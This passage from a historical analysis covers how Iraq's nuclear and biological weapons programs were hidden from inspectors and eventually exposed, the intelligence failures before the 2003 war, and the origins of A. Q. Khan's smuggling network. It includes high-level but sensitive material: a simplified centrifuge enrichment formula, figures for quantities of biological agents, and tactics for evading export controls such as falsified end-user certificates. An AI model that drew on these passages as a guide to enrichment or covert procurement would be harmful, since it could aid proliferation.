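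His claim to have raised the alarm is weaker. The newspaper reported that he had mentioned Iraq in a paper for the 1980 review conference of the non-proliferation treaty. By his own detailed account, he put a sentence about Iraq's interest in large magnets in a draft and showed the draft to several researchers. He then removed the whole chapter before the paper went to the delegates, because he feared that publishing it might endanger him and his former colleagues. The same draft said that a calutron plant would be "very difficult to conceal".

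Gsponer also argues that Western agencies must have known about the calutrons and that the 1991 inspections helped cover this up. The bombing of Tarmiya is strong evidence against this. Commanders who knew it was Iraq's main enrichment plant would hardly have left the first strike to a diverted aircraft. His claim that governments knew about Iraq's wider nuclear ambitions and did little to stop them is better supported.

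### How IAEA inspection changed

Before 1991 the IAEA had never used its power to call a special inspection, and no government had asked it to do so in Iraq. Its directors also refused to work with intelligence agencies. Inspectors in Iraq found that they most needed tips from governments, unannounced visits and access to undeclared buildings.

The agency applied some of this in other countries. In 1995 its members agreed on measures for finding undeclared nuclear work, and in 1996 it began using environmental samples in routine inspections. An inspector wipes a surface with a ten-centimetre square of cotton, and a laboratory measures the uranium-235 and uranium-238 in individual specks of dust. If a site has handled only natural uranium, a single enriched particle needs explaining. By 2002 inspectors were taking several hundred samples a year. The 1997 protocol allowed them to use this method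 more widely.

With these methods, inspectors would have had a much better chance of detecting the work at Tuwaitha, where they were already visiting nearby buildings. The work at Tarmiya would have been harder to detect, because someone had to suspect the site before inspectors could take samples there.

### The three dates

The count of years the program stayed hidden can start in late 1981, when Iraq decided to produce highly enriched uranium in secret. Iraq says it formally decided to build weapons only in 1988, but it had little other reason to make such material in a hidden plant.

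The date of first suspicion depends on which part of the program is meant. Israel suspected a plutonium program before it bombed Osirak, and Western agencies suspected secret enrichment by August 1990 at the latest. No government is known to have suspected the calutrons before May or June 1991. Gsponer suspected them in 1979, but his evidence was one conversation about a magnet, more than two years before Iraq decided to pursue calutrons.

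The best date for confirmation of the enrichment program is the day the convoy was photographed, and the best date for its public exposure is the day of Iraq's declaration. Proof that Iraq was designing a bomb came on 23 September 1991.

| | Date | Years after the 1981 decision | Years after the 1988 decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suspicion of secret enrichment | by August 1990 | less than 9 | less than 3 |
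| Confirmation | 28 June 1991 | about 9½ | about 3 |
| Public exposure | 7 July 1991 | about 9½ | about 3 |

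## Iraq's biological weapons program under inspection, 1991–1995

Inspectors uncovered Iraq's calutrons within two months of arriving in May 1991. The biological weapons program stayed hidden for four more years, although the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspectors looking for it also had the right to go anywhere. The Security Council had set up UNSCOM to eliminate Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and its long-range missiles. Its inspectors visited the main germ factory in September 1991 and suspected its purpose, but they could not prove it until they worked out how much growth medium for bacteria Iraq had imported.

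The program was small, which made it easier to hide. It probably cost tens of millions of dollars, according to *The Biological Weapons Programme*, a history by UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM in 1999. By comparison, Iraq spent hundreds of millions on chemical weapons.

### What Iraq had made by January 1991

Iraq first tried to develop biological weapons in 1974, at an institute that answered to the security services. The government closed it a few years later for achieving little and imprisoned some of the staff for exaggerating their results. In 1985 scientists at Muthanna, the main chemical weapons complex, restarted the work with a staff of 10. The group moved to Salman Pak, south of Baghdad, in 1987, and the next year Iraq built a dedicated factory in the desert at Al Hakam.

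Iraq started making botulinum toxin, which paralyses muscles, at Al Hakam in April 1989 and anthrax a month later. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it rushed to produce more and load it into weapons. It took over a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Daura, a Baghdad suburb, to make extra toxin. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (October 1995) gives the amounts below, which Iraq eventually declared.

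| Agent | Litres of concentrate made | Litres loaded into weapons | Bombs | Missile warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulinum toxin | at least 19,000 | nearly 10,000 | 100 | 13 |
| Anthrax | 8,500 | about 6,500 | 50 | 10 |
| Aflatoxin, a fungal poison that causes liver cancer | 2,200 | 1,580 | 16 | 2 |

UNSCOM could not confirm these figures, and Iraq later lowered its count of the bombs from 166 to 157. In early January 1991, Iraq moved the weapons to hiding places around the country, where they stayed throughout the war. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, judged in *Biological Warfare* (2004) that the weapons were poorly designed but could have worked in some circumstances.

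### What Iraq told the inspectors in 1991

The ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare its biological weapons. In a letter of 18 April 1991, it denied having any. Hussein Kamel, who ran the country's weapons industries, had decided not to declare the program, and Saddam Hussein approved.

In May Iraq gave the UN a list of civilian sites with fermenters or other equipment for handling microbes. The list included Al Hakam and Daura. Declaring them was a sensible way to hide their purpose, since inspectors would have been much more suspicious of an undeclared fermentation plant in the desert.

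When the first biological inspection team arrived in August, Iraq admitted to some military research at Salman Pak but said the work had never gone beyond the laboratory. Bombing had already wrecked the laboratories, so Iraq lost little by admitting to the research.

Iraqi staff had spent the summer preparing for the inspectors by decontaminating equipment, altering research papers and agreeing on false accounts of their work. According to *Biological Warfare*, the program's scientists had to sign a document forbidding them, under threat of execution, to tell inspectors about germ production. Iraq says it also secretly destroyed its biological weapons that summer.

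Inspectors handled some of the evidence without recognizing it. In October 1991 UNSCOM's chemical weapons team supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs that Iraq had built to carry biological agents. The bombs had black stripes, and some had a different inner coating, but the inspectors did not understand what these features meant. In 1992 they counted fragments of missile warheads that Iraq had described as chemical, but nobody tested the fragments for anthrax until 1995.

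### How Iraq hid Al Hakam

Foreign companies had largely designed and built Iraq's chemical weapons complex, and their presence helped to expose it. Iraq therefore built Al Hakam without foreign contractors and bought its equipment in the names of other organisations, according to UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq*. For one fermenter, officials falsified the end-user certificate, in which a buyer states where equipment will go and who will run it. In 1988 they prepared a fake production building at another site so that they could order large fermenters from a Swiss company. They failed to get an export licence and took fermenters from an Iraqi veterinary vaccine factory instead.

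These precautions worked very well against foreign intelligence. During the war, the coalition bombed and destroyed a baby milk factory that it mistook for a key germ weapons plant, but it did not attack Al Hakam. Governments later gave UNSCOM tips about suspected sites. None of the tips mentioned Al Hakam, and none of the sites that inspectors visited because of them had been part of the program.

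By the time inspectors first saw Al Hakam, in September 1991, its staff were making pesticide and growing yeast, or trying to, as "single-cell protein" for animal feed. The inspectors doubted that this was the site's only purpose. It had air-defence units around it, bunker-like buildings and long distances between its areas. Iraq had also built it hurriedly, for a business that made little economic sense.

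But the inspectors also had reasons to believe the Iraqis. A laboratory found no biological warfare agents in samples from the equipment. The plant also had so little protection against escaping germs that the inspectors assumed dangerous ones could not have been made there. They suspected Iraq had planned to use Al Hakam for weapons later, but it had already produced thousands of litres of anthrax and botulinum toxin. UNSCOM made only one limited visit in 1992 and another in 1993, while Iraq enlarged the plant.

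The April 1995 United Nations *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* describes expensive filters that cleaned the air entering and leaving Al Hakam's animal house. Iraq said they prevented the spread of animal diseases, but they would have been far more useful for experiments with infectious germs. A potential supplier said that Iraq had ordered a similar system for a laboratory building, which Iraq denied. When inspectors asked for that building's ventilation plan, the Iraqis said they had lost the page. They also could not produce any public announcement of Al Hakam, which they called one of the largest single-cell protein plants in the world.

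### Counting the growth medium

In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed all its information on the biological program and tried to draw up a material balance for growth medium, the nutrient mixture used to grow bacteria. It had asked Iraq's suppliers and their governments what Iraq had bought. Even if Iraqi staff scrubbed every trace of anthrax from a fermenter, the medium they had used would still be missing from Iraq's stocks.

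Iraq acknowledged that a state purchasing office had imported nearly 39 tonnes of medium in 1988. It said the purchase was for hospitals, which use medium to identify patients' infections. By Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kg a year, so the shipment would have lasted them

*39,000 kg ÷ 200 kg per year = 195 years*

The manufacturers guaranteed the medium for only four or five years. In five years the hospitals could have used at most 1 tonne.

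Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Even if the hospitals had used nothing but this shipment from 1988 to 1994, their consumption would explain very little of the gap:

*39 tonnes imported − 22 found − (7 years × 0.2 tonnes) = 15.6 tonnes unexplained*

The true gap was probably larger, because the health ministry was also buying growth medium for hospitals through its own import office. UNSCOM had information about further large purchases in 1989 and 1990. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* summarises an account by Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, a former inspector, who gives later totals of 42 tonnes imported and 20 tonnes missing.

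Iraq called the 1988 order a one-off mistake. It said it had sent the missing 17 tonnes of medium to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed all of it and the paperwork after the Gulf War. By this account, it had sent none to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. It had not replaced what the hospitals lost, although it had tonnes of the same medium in storage. Iraq produced documents to show that the health ministry had received the shipment, then admitted that officials had "recreated" them.

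The packaging did not fit Iraq's explanation either. Hospitals normally get medium in packs of a kilogram or less because it spoils quickly once opened, but Iraq had bought drums of 25 to 100 kg. It had also ordered only a few types of medium. These were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin, but did not include the types hospitals used most.

Iraq had committed itself to saying that the medium was for hospitals, and the calculation made that claim almost impossible to believe. It did not prove that Iraq had made weapons, since vaccine factories also use medium in large quantities. Iraq's other procurement also suggested a weapons program. A supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax. Iraq had also bought four machines for filling containers. It said that bombing had destroyed them at Salman Pak, but it had previously told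 inspectors that it moved all the equipment out of the site before the bombing started.

### Iraq's first admission

After the review, inspectors interviewed more than 50 Iraqis, and in February 1995 UNSCOM confronted Iraq with its findings. Iraq denied everything, and in March it submitted another "full, final and complete disclosure" that still described a small defensive project with ten staff.

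It is unclear how certain UNSCOM was by then. In a 1996 report, reproduced in part in FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, it recalled reaching the "unequivocal conclusion" that Iraq had produced biological weapons. Its reports at the time were more cautious. In April 1995 it told the Security Council that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had used the missing supplies to make biological agents. It repeated this in June, in the United Nations' *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995). UNSCOM may have toned down its reports to the Council, or it may have remembered being more certain than it was because Iraq had since confessed.

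Iraq had a reason to deal with the biological issue because the Security Council would not lift its ban on Iraqi oil exports until Iraq had given up its banned weapons. In late May, Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz offered to settle the issue if UNSCOM first declared the chemical and missile investigations closed. UNSCOM's head, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, did not close them, but he reported in June that most of the work in those areas was complete. Aziz decided that the report was encouraging enough to go ahead with settling the biological issue.

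On 1 July 1995 Iraqi officials told Ekéus in a short oral presentation that Iraq had had an offensive program and had made large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam. They insisted that Iraq had never put any into weapons. Later that month they drafted a written version. Inspectors suspected that the Iraqis had adjusted the production figures to make the missing growth medium seem accounted for, and advised them not to submit the draft.

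### Kamel's defection and the chicken farm

Iraq submitted the declaration anyway, three days before Hussein Kamel left the country.

| Date in 1995 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July | Iraq admits producing biological agents but denies making weapons |
| 4 August | Iraq formally submits the same account in writing |
| 7 August | Kamel leaves Baghdad; he reaches Jordan the next day |
| 13–14 August | Iraq invites Ekéus back and drops a threat to end cooperation on 31 August |
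| 17 August | Iraq withdraws its declaration and admits filling 166 bombs and 25 warheads |
| 20 August | UNSCOM collects documents at a farm said to be Kamel's |
| Afterwards | Ekéus meets Kamel in Jordan on his way home |

On 20 August Ekéus complained publicly that Iraq had not given him a single document to support its new account. As his team prepared to leave for the airfield, an Iraqi general asked him to stop at the farm. In a locked chicken house, the team found boxes containing more than half a million pages, along with microfiches, computer disks, videotapes and weapon parts. Most of the papers concerned the nuclear program.

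Aziz said that Kamel had hidden all this information without the leadership's knowledge. Kamel was convenient to blame because he had just defected, but the evidence contradicts Aziz's claim. Saddam had personally approved concealing Al Hakam. Iraqi officials also admitted that in the summer of 1991 a "high authority" had ordered weapons sites to pack up their important documents for the security services to collect. The boxes contained nothing from the headquarters of Kamel's organisation or from the defence ministry's archives. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq was still withholding documents.

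### Did a defector expose the program?

Iraq admitted producing biological agents five weeks before Kamel defected. UNMOVIC attributes that admission to pressure from inspectors, including their investigation of the growth medium. A common account, given in NTI's *Iraq Biological Overview*, is therefore wrong to say that his defection made Iraq admit to producing the agents as well as to putting them in weapons.

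Kamel's defection did lead to the disclosure of the biological weapons, as the common account says, but Iraq admitted to them before Ekéus had spoken to him, presumably because it expected him to talk. When they met, Kamel provided what UNSCOM called useful information and also said that Iraq had destroyed its stocks.

Inspectors might have found out about the weapons without him, but probably not soon. UNSCOM wrote in the United Nations' *Tenth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (December 1995) that the new information confirmed what it had long believed and greatly sped up its work. That seems too generous to the inspectors. They had repeatedly visited the Daura plant since 1991 and judged it legitimate, and they did not know that Iraq had made aflatoxin at an agricultural research centre at Fudaliyah. In June they had told the Security Council that they had a good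 overall picture of Iraq's chemical weapons, but the August disclosures showed that Iraq had made the nerve agent VX on an industrial scale, which it had previously denied.

Laboratory proof came last, in 1996, when inspectors found raised levels of anthrax spores at places in Al Hakam where Iraq said it had dumped the agent, and anthrax DNA on fragments of the weapons. Iraq demolished the whole plant that year under UN supervision. Iraq never fully accounted for the growth medium. A participant in the program later told the Iraq Survey Group that about 550 kg of medium that Iraq had declared "lost" was used to make anthrax it never declared.

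### The three dates

The program's age can be counted from 1974, when Iraq says it first adopted a policy of acquiring biological weapons, or from 1985, when work resumed at Muthanna. The later date is better because the first attempt failed and Iraq closed the institute responsible.

The coalition suspected Iraq of having a biological weapons program by January 1991 at the latest, when its aircraft bombed Salman Pak and other suspected biological sites. Confirmation that Iraq had produced biological agents came between February 1995, when UNSCOM confronted Iraq, and 1 July, when Iraq admitted it. The table dates public exposure from Iraq's two admissions, although the UN did not publish a detailed account until October.

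| | Date | Years after 1974 | Years after 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suspicion | by January 1991 | about 17 | less than 6 |
| Confirmation of production | between February and 1 July 1995 | about 21 | about 10 |
| Public exposure | 1 July 1995 (production) and 17 August 1995 (weapons) | about 21 | about 10 |

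## Iraq in 2003: a program that no longer existed taken for a hidden one

By 1996 Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, giving the threat from Iraq's weapons as their main reason. They believed the programs still existed, partly because Iraq had successfully deceived them in the past.

### What governments believed before the war

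UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and stayed away for almost four years. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The British government had made similar claims in a dossier the month before. In *Cheaters Dilemma*, a lecture based on Iraqi and UN records, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2023) recounts that governments that opposed the war also thought Iraq might have such weapons.

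The inspectors returned in November 2002. They found that a new missile, the Al Samud II, could fly about 30 kilometres beyond the UN's 150-kilometre limit, but they found no active nuclear, chemical or biological program. The invasion began before they had finished.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, military and CIA teams hunted separately for Iraqis connected with the weapons. By the CIA's account, officials in Washington soon saw that the separate searches weren't working and created the Iraq Survey Group in May 2003. Its chief adviser on weapons was David Kay, who had led the team that photographed the calutron convoy in 1991. Kay's successor, Charles Duelfer, presented the final report to the Senate in October 2004, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded* (2004). The group set out its main findings in *Regime Strategic Intent*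 and its accompanying volumes.

| | What Iraq had ended or destroyed | What it still had in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Program ended in 1991, with no concerted effort to restart it | Scientists with fading skills |
| Chemical | Undeclared stocks destroyed in 1991, with no credible sign of new production | A few old munitions; probably the ability to make mustard gas in quantity within three to six months |
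| Biological | Stocks probably destroyed in 1991–92; program abandoned by 1996 | Some seed cultures and dual-use equipment |
| Missiles | No sign of Scud-type missiles kept after 1991 | Missiles that broke the range limit, and designs for ranges of up to 1,000 km |

The group also judged that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild his arsenal once UN sanctions ended. That finding is less secure than the one about stockpiles because Iraq had no written plan and no staff working on one, so the group relied on what Saddam's lieutenants said they had understood from his occasional remarks.

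Many of the people the group questioned were prisoners who feared prosecution, and they often blamed colleagues who were dead or had fled the country. Looters or Iraqi officials had stripped some laboratories, and Iraq had too many conventional munitions for anyone to check them all. The group judged that Iraq had destroyed at least 132 of the 157 biological bombs it had declared, so the remains of up to 25 may still be undiscovered. The group also learned of secret intelligence-service laboratories unknown to UN inspectors, but found no evidence that they were used for military work. Given these gaps, the group could have missed stray munitions, but it is unlikely to have missed the active programs that Washington and London had described.

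### Weapons destroyed without records

In the summer of 1991, after inspectors had caught Iraq moving its calutrons, Iraq still had thousands of chemical weapons and some biological ones that the inspectors didn't know about. Iraqi crews secretly burned, blew up or buried these weapons. Several officials later independently told inspectors that they had feared an attack if Iraq admitted to having more weapons.

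Iraq also got rid of most of the records that could have confirmed the destruction, according to a CIA review quoted in Pauly's *Sanctions with Inspectors* (2025). When Iraq told UNSCOM about the operation in March 1992, it could not prove its account. The inspectors could not tell from their material balance whether Iraq had destroyed a missing warhead without witnesses or hidden it.

Some of the surviving papers would have revealed other secrets. Iraq withheld documents on how it had used up and destroyed its Scud fuel because they showed that it had made its own oxidizer, one of the fuel's ingredients. The security services had carried out much of the destruction, and Iraq did not want to discuss them at all. The services had close ties to the biological program, which had tested agents on political prisoners, and senior officials worried among themselves about a new Nuremberg trial. After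 his capture, Saddam conceded that destroying weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake.

### What Kamel told the inspectors

On 22 August 1995, two weeks after fleeing to Jordan, Hussein Kamel talked to Rolf Ekéus and two other officials for about three hours. Asked about biological weapons, he said "nothing remained", according to UNSCOM/IAEA's *Note for the File* (1995). He said Iraq had destroyed all its missiles but kept blueprints, moulds and two launchers. Asia Times' *selective reading and choice friends* (2003) quotes a later page of the same document, where he said, "I ordered the destruction of all chemical weapons." The British Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000* gives a matching summary.

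Kamel was right that Iraq no longer had the weapons, but the inspectors had reasons to be careful. He had directed much of the concealment himself. He first said that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after the inspections began, then said it had done so before. He also denied that Iraq had ordered an emergency project to build a bomb from reactor fuel, though Iraqi officials had just admitted it. But a defector hoping for Western support had more to gain by claiming that Saddam still had weapons.

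American officials later remembered Kamel's defection mainly as proof of Iraqi deceit. Vice President Dick Cheney said it showed that governments often learn more from defectors than from inspections. Kamel himself had told the inspectors that they were "very effective in Iraq".

### How missing evidence became a sign of better hiding

In October 1991 the CIA concluded that Iraq was resisting inspections more to keep its options open than because it feared its past would be exposed. That was a sensible conclusion in 1991, the year inspectors found Iraq's calutrons. According to Braut-Hegghammer, the agency never seriously reconsidered that conclusion, even after inspectors privately told Washington and London in 1992 that Iraq's weapons no longer threatened the region and that the remaining work was mostly accounting.

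The disclosures of August 1995 hurt Iraq's case, although they should have helped it. In a later review, the CIA accepted that they were a real attempt to come clean and that major concealment had ended that year. But some of them concerned weapons work that nobody had suspected, which convinced Western analysts that Iraq was extremely good at hiding things. From then on, analysts saw any admission as proof of earlier lying and suspected that any denial was another lie.

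Iraqi attempts to avoid trouble also made it look as if Iraq were hiding a program. American agencies intercepted orders to clean up a site before inspectors arrived, and Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented this to the Security Council in February 2003 as evidence of a cover-up. Helfont (2023) explains in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* that Iraqi records seized after the invasion show officials were worried that residue from a program that had ended long before would set off a false alarm. Officials also told guards never to mention nerve gas in their communications, although Iraq had none.

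The analysts were right to distrust Iraq's statements, but they mistakenly treated its history of lying as evidence about what Iraq had in 2003.

### Curveball and the germ trucks

The most detailed account of a current biological program came from an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making germ weapons in trucks. The Germans passed his reports to the American military under the code name Curveball. Powell used his story in the February speech, but the CIA could not question him until a year after the invasion.

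The story of mobile factories was attractive because it would have explained why inspectors kept finding nothing. It persisted even though satellite photographs of one site showed a wall across the path the trucks were supposed to take. Some analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites.

The Iraq Survey Group found no suitable vehicles or documents, and everyone it interviewed who might have been involved denied it. *Biological Warfare* reports "severe doubts" about the source's credibility. American forces had captured two suspicious trailers in 2003, but the group concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for producing hydrogen. In 2011 Curveball admitted to a British newspaper that he had made the story up to bring down Saddam.

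The defector who revealed Iraq's calutrons in 1991 had also told an unlikely story. Inspectors had photographs of the magnets he described within weeks, whereas nobody ever found any of the alleged trucks for making germ weapons.

### The cheater's dilemma

In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues that Iraq's early deception left it with no good way to show that it had stopped. Further admissions exposed earlier lies and made the Security Council less likely to lift sanctions, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place.

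In July 1995, Iraq admitted making biological agents but not biological weapons. It had concealed its biological bombs and warheads within its declarations about chemical weapons. Kamel, who was still in Baghdad, warned that admitting to them would reopen every file and leave Iraq under sanctions forever. Officials settled on the partial admission, which was hard to believe because Iraq had little reason to make so much agent and never load any of it into a weapon.

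Early in 2002, Iraqi officials considered publishing their old weapons declarations in newspapers to answer American and British accusations. They decided against it because the declarations would expose former suppliers, reveal military details of missiles and spread information that non-proliferation treaties restrict. None of the objections in the files was that Iraq had an active program. That December, officials removed some historical information from a new declaration to the UN because they feared that Washington would use it to justify an invasion, but the omissions then counted against them.

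Saddam also had trouble getting his own people to cooperate. Ministers spent hours pleading with staff to believe the order to help inspectors was genuine. Some scientists hid centrifuge designs in their gardens, hoping to sell them or waiting for the regime to fall. As a result, the documents inspectors wanted were sometimes missing even when the government was willing to hand them over.

Helfont describes another obstacle, which the scholar Gregory Koblentz identified. The Special Security Organization, which ran the concealment in 1991, also protected Saddam from coups. To explain its old deceptions fully, Iraq would have had to open the organization to inspectors when American intelligence had penetrated the inspections and Washington wanted Saddam gone.

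Pauly thinks Braut-Hegghammer blames Iraqi mismanagement too much. Threats can persuade a government to comply only if it expects compliance to end the punishment, and Iraq had good reason to doubt that it would. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Pauly's theory accounts well for Iraq's decision to end cooperation in 1998, but he concedes that it doesn't explain why Saddam let the inspectors back in four years later.

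### Did Saddam want the world to stay unsure?

A competing view is that Saddam deliberately left doubt about whether he had weapons in order to frighten Iran. This view became popular after he told George Piro, the FBI agent who questioned him in captivity, that he had feared an Iranian invasion. An Iraqi general called the strategy "deterrence by doubt" in a study for the American government. For months after the 2003 invasion, some senior Iraqi officials still thought weapons might be hidden somewhere, which suggests that Saddam had left even them unsure.

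But the general later withdrew the claim and said that Western news reports had influenced him. Helfont writes that scholars have found no trace of the strategy in millions of pages of Iraqi records. Iraq had also been saying publicly for a decade that it had no such weapons, which would have undermined an attempt to deter anyone with them. Saddam said the same in private, telling his colleagues in a recorded meeting in 1998, "We have nothing; not even one screw."

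The lack of any record counts against a deliberate strategy and is not proof that Saddam hid one well. He may have kept such a plan to himself, and he may have been glad if Iran remained uncertain, but Braut-Hegghammer's explanation has much better support.

### What the official inquiries concluded

The US Senate's intelligence committee reported in July 2004 that most of the main judgements in the October 2002 estimate were either overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. In March 2005, a commission appointed by President Bush reported that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. They had collected too little intelligence and analysed it badly. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the agencies' conclusions, but it had no authority to examine how politicians used the intelligence.

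A British review led by Lord Butler also reported in July 2004. It found no deliberate distortion, but said the government's dossier had gone to the outer limits of the available intelligence. The Iraq Inquiry, led by John Chilcot, was harsher. It concluded in 2016 that ministers had presented the threat with a certainty that the intelligence didn't justify. It also found that neither the committee that prepares intelligence assessments for ministers nor policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had the weapons.

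The CIA's declassified review of its own work reached much the same conclusion. TIME summarised it as an admission that analysts believed Saddam was still lying about having such weapons because he had lied about it before.

### How much should an empty search change a belief?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, makes the analysts' error easier to see. The numbers here are illustrative, and no agency is known to have used them.

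An analyst is 80 per cent sure that a country has a hidden program. Inspectors search and find nothing. If the program exists, its owners hide it so well that a search would find nothing 90 per cent of the time. If there is no program, a search always finds nothing. The probability that the program exists is now

*(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.72 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 0.78*

In a hundred such cases, 80 countries would have a program. Searches would find nothing in 72 of those 80 and in all of the other 20. Of the 92 empty searches, 72, or 78 per cent, would therefore be in countries with a program, so an empty search lowers the analyst's belief only from 80 to 78 per cent.

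An analyst who remained suspicious after one such search would therefore be reasoning correctly. More searches like it would lower the probability that a program existed only slowly. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a real program, it would take 14 empty searches to bring that probability below one half. If they all missed the same well-hidden building for the same reason, even 14 would prove little. A single search that would miss a real program only 30 per cent of the time would cut the probability to about 55 per cent.

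Finding nothing can never make it more likely that a weapons program exists, however poor the search, because a search of a country without one will always find nothing. Analysts who took the lack of evidence in Iraq as a sign of a hidden program were revising their estimates in the wrong direction.

A subtler version of the mistake is to conclude from an empty search that the country is even better at hiding than anyone thought. If the analyst therefore raises the 90 per cent to 99, the probability comes out at 79.8 per cent, almost where it started. An analyst who does this after every search will hardly change their mind, however many times the inspectors find nothing.

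## The A. Q. Khan network

In 2003, American and British intelligence agencies broke up a nuclear smuggling ring led by Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment program and had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Western governments had known about Khan since the late 1970s, but they thought he was only buying for Pakistan's bomb. The CIA received reports in 1989 that he was also selling, but it took another decade to understand how much.

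### Urenco and the stolen designs

Khan moved from India to Pakistan in 1952 and later earned a doctorate in metallurgy in Europe. In May 1972 he joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company developing centrifuges to enrich uranium for power stations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005), his job authorized him to see only "confidential" material, but over three and a half years he saw top-secret files on every part of the process.

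India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and Pakistan urgently wanted one of its own. In December 1975 Khan flew home with his family, supposedly for a holiday, and took copied designs with him. He resigned by post. The Arms Control Association's *Turning a Blind Eye Again?* adds that he took a list of about 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. The list may have been as useful as the designs, because Pakistan couldn't make most of the parts itself.

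### What a gas centrifuge does

A gas centrifuge is a thin upright cylinder that spins very fast in a vacuum. Operators feed it uranium hexafluoride, a gas. The molecules that contain uranium-238 are slightly heavier than those with uranium-235, so the spin presses them harder against the wall, and the gas near the centre ends up with a little more uranium-235. In the simplest case,

*enrichment factor = e^(difference in molar mass × wall speed² ÷ (2 × gas constant × temperature))*

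At room temperature, in a centrifuge whose wall moves at 400 metres a second, the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is about 1.10 times as high at the centre as at the wall. Turning natural uranium into weapon-grade uranium, which is 90 per cent uranium-235, means raising that ratio by a factor of about 1,240. That would take roughly 75 such steps. Real machines also circulate the gas from end to end, which improves the separation and reduces the number of steps. But each machine handles very little gas, so a plant needs thousands of them, linked by pipes into "cascades". Anyone building a plant therefore has to order casings, valves and bearings by the thousand.

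### Shopping for Pakistan's bomb

Khan soon won the right to run enrichment in Pakistan without oversight from the country's atomic energy commission. From 1976 he bought equipment in Europe through Pakistani embassies, starting with firms connected to Urenco. He later boasted that suppliers "begged us to purchase their goods".

Foreign governments noticed quickly. In 1978 a British company sold Pakistan electronics of a kind used in enrichment, and the investigations that followed led to Khan. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of writing two letters asking for classified information, but the conviction was overturned because he had never received a proper summons.

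By then American priorities had changed. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the United States needed Pakistan as a route for aid to the Afghan resistance. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, wrote to President Carter that "our security policy toward Pakistan cannot be dictated by our nonproliferation policy". The Reagan administration then pushed through a $3.2 billion aid package that came with a six-year waiver of the nuclear sanctions.

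American agencies collected plenty of information on Khan's purchases, including intercepted faxes and telexes from German and Swiss firms. In a 1984 appraisal of the local CIA chief, the American ambassador to Pakistan wrote that he would sleep better if the chief's staff found out less. The Arms Control Association calls American policy a deliberate "blind eye". At the time, Senator John Glenn publicly warned that Pakistani nuclear technology could end up in the Middle East, particularly in Iran.

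### How the buyer became a seller

By the mid-1980s Khan had working designs, a laboratory that nobody audited, a growing surplus of centrifuges and parts, and a group of European suppliers who had become rich on Pakistani orders. He needed only customers, whose orders his existing contacts could fill.

Nobody outside the network knows when Khan decided to sell centrifuge technology. His earliest offer on record was to a senior Libyan official at a meeting in January 1984, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). The Libyans declined because they thought the project was beyond their scientists and industry. They left the meeting out when they gave the agency a history of their program in 2003, and the agency learned of such early contacts only in 2007, from members of the network.

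Iran became the first known customer in 1987 and kept buying for at least a decade. Khan also advertised. From the late 1980s his scientists published papers on centrifuges, detailed enough to show their expertise, and his laboratory handed out brochures for related equipment at arms fairs. He travelled to at least a dozen countries in the Middle East and Africa looking for buyers, though bombs were harder to sell than he had expected.

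| Country | What Khan offered or supplied | Terms or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Libya, 1984 | Centrifuge technology | Libya declined |
| Iran, from 1987 | Centrifuge designs, parts and used machines | About $3 million in cash for two containers in 1994–95 |
| Libya, 1989–91 | Drawings and some components | Libya thought it had overpaid |
| Iraq, 1990 | Bomb designs and help with enrichment | No deal |
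| North Korea, by the late 1990s | Centrifuge technology | Probably exchanged for missiles |
| Syria, 1997 | Advice to acquire nuclear weapons | A cold reception |
| Libya, from 1995 | A complete enrichment plant and, later, weapon designs | About $100 million |

The North Korean sale is the least certain. Pakistan paid cash for North Korean missiles until it ran short of foreign currency around 1996. American analysts think the two countries then switched to barter. American intelligence knew of at least 13 visits by Khan to North Korea.

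### Factories that did not know the customer

The network could supply Iran partly with Pakistan's old machines. But Libya wanted a whole plant and had very little industry, so Khan's associates had to get one built elsewhere. The IAEA traced the manufacture and shipping of the equipment to 13 countries, including Japan, South Korea and Liechtenstein.

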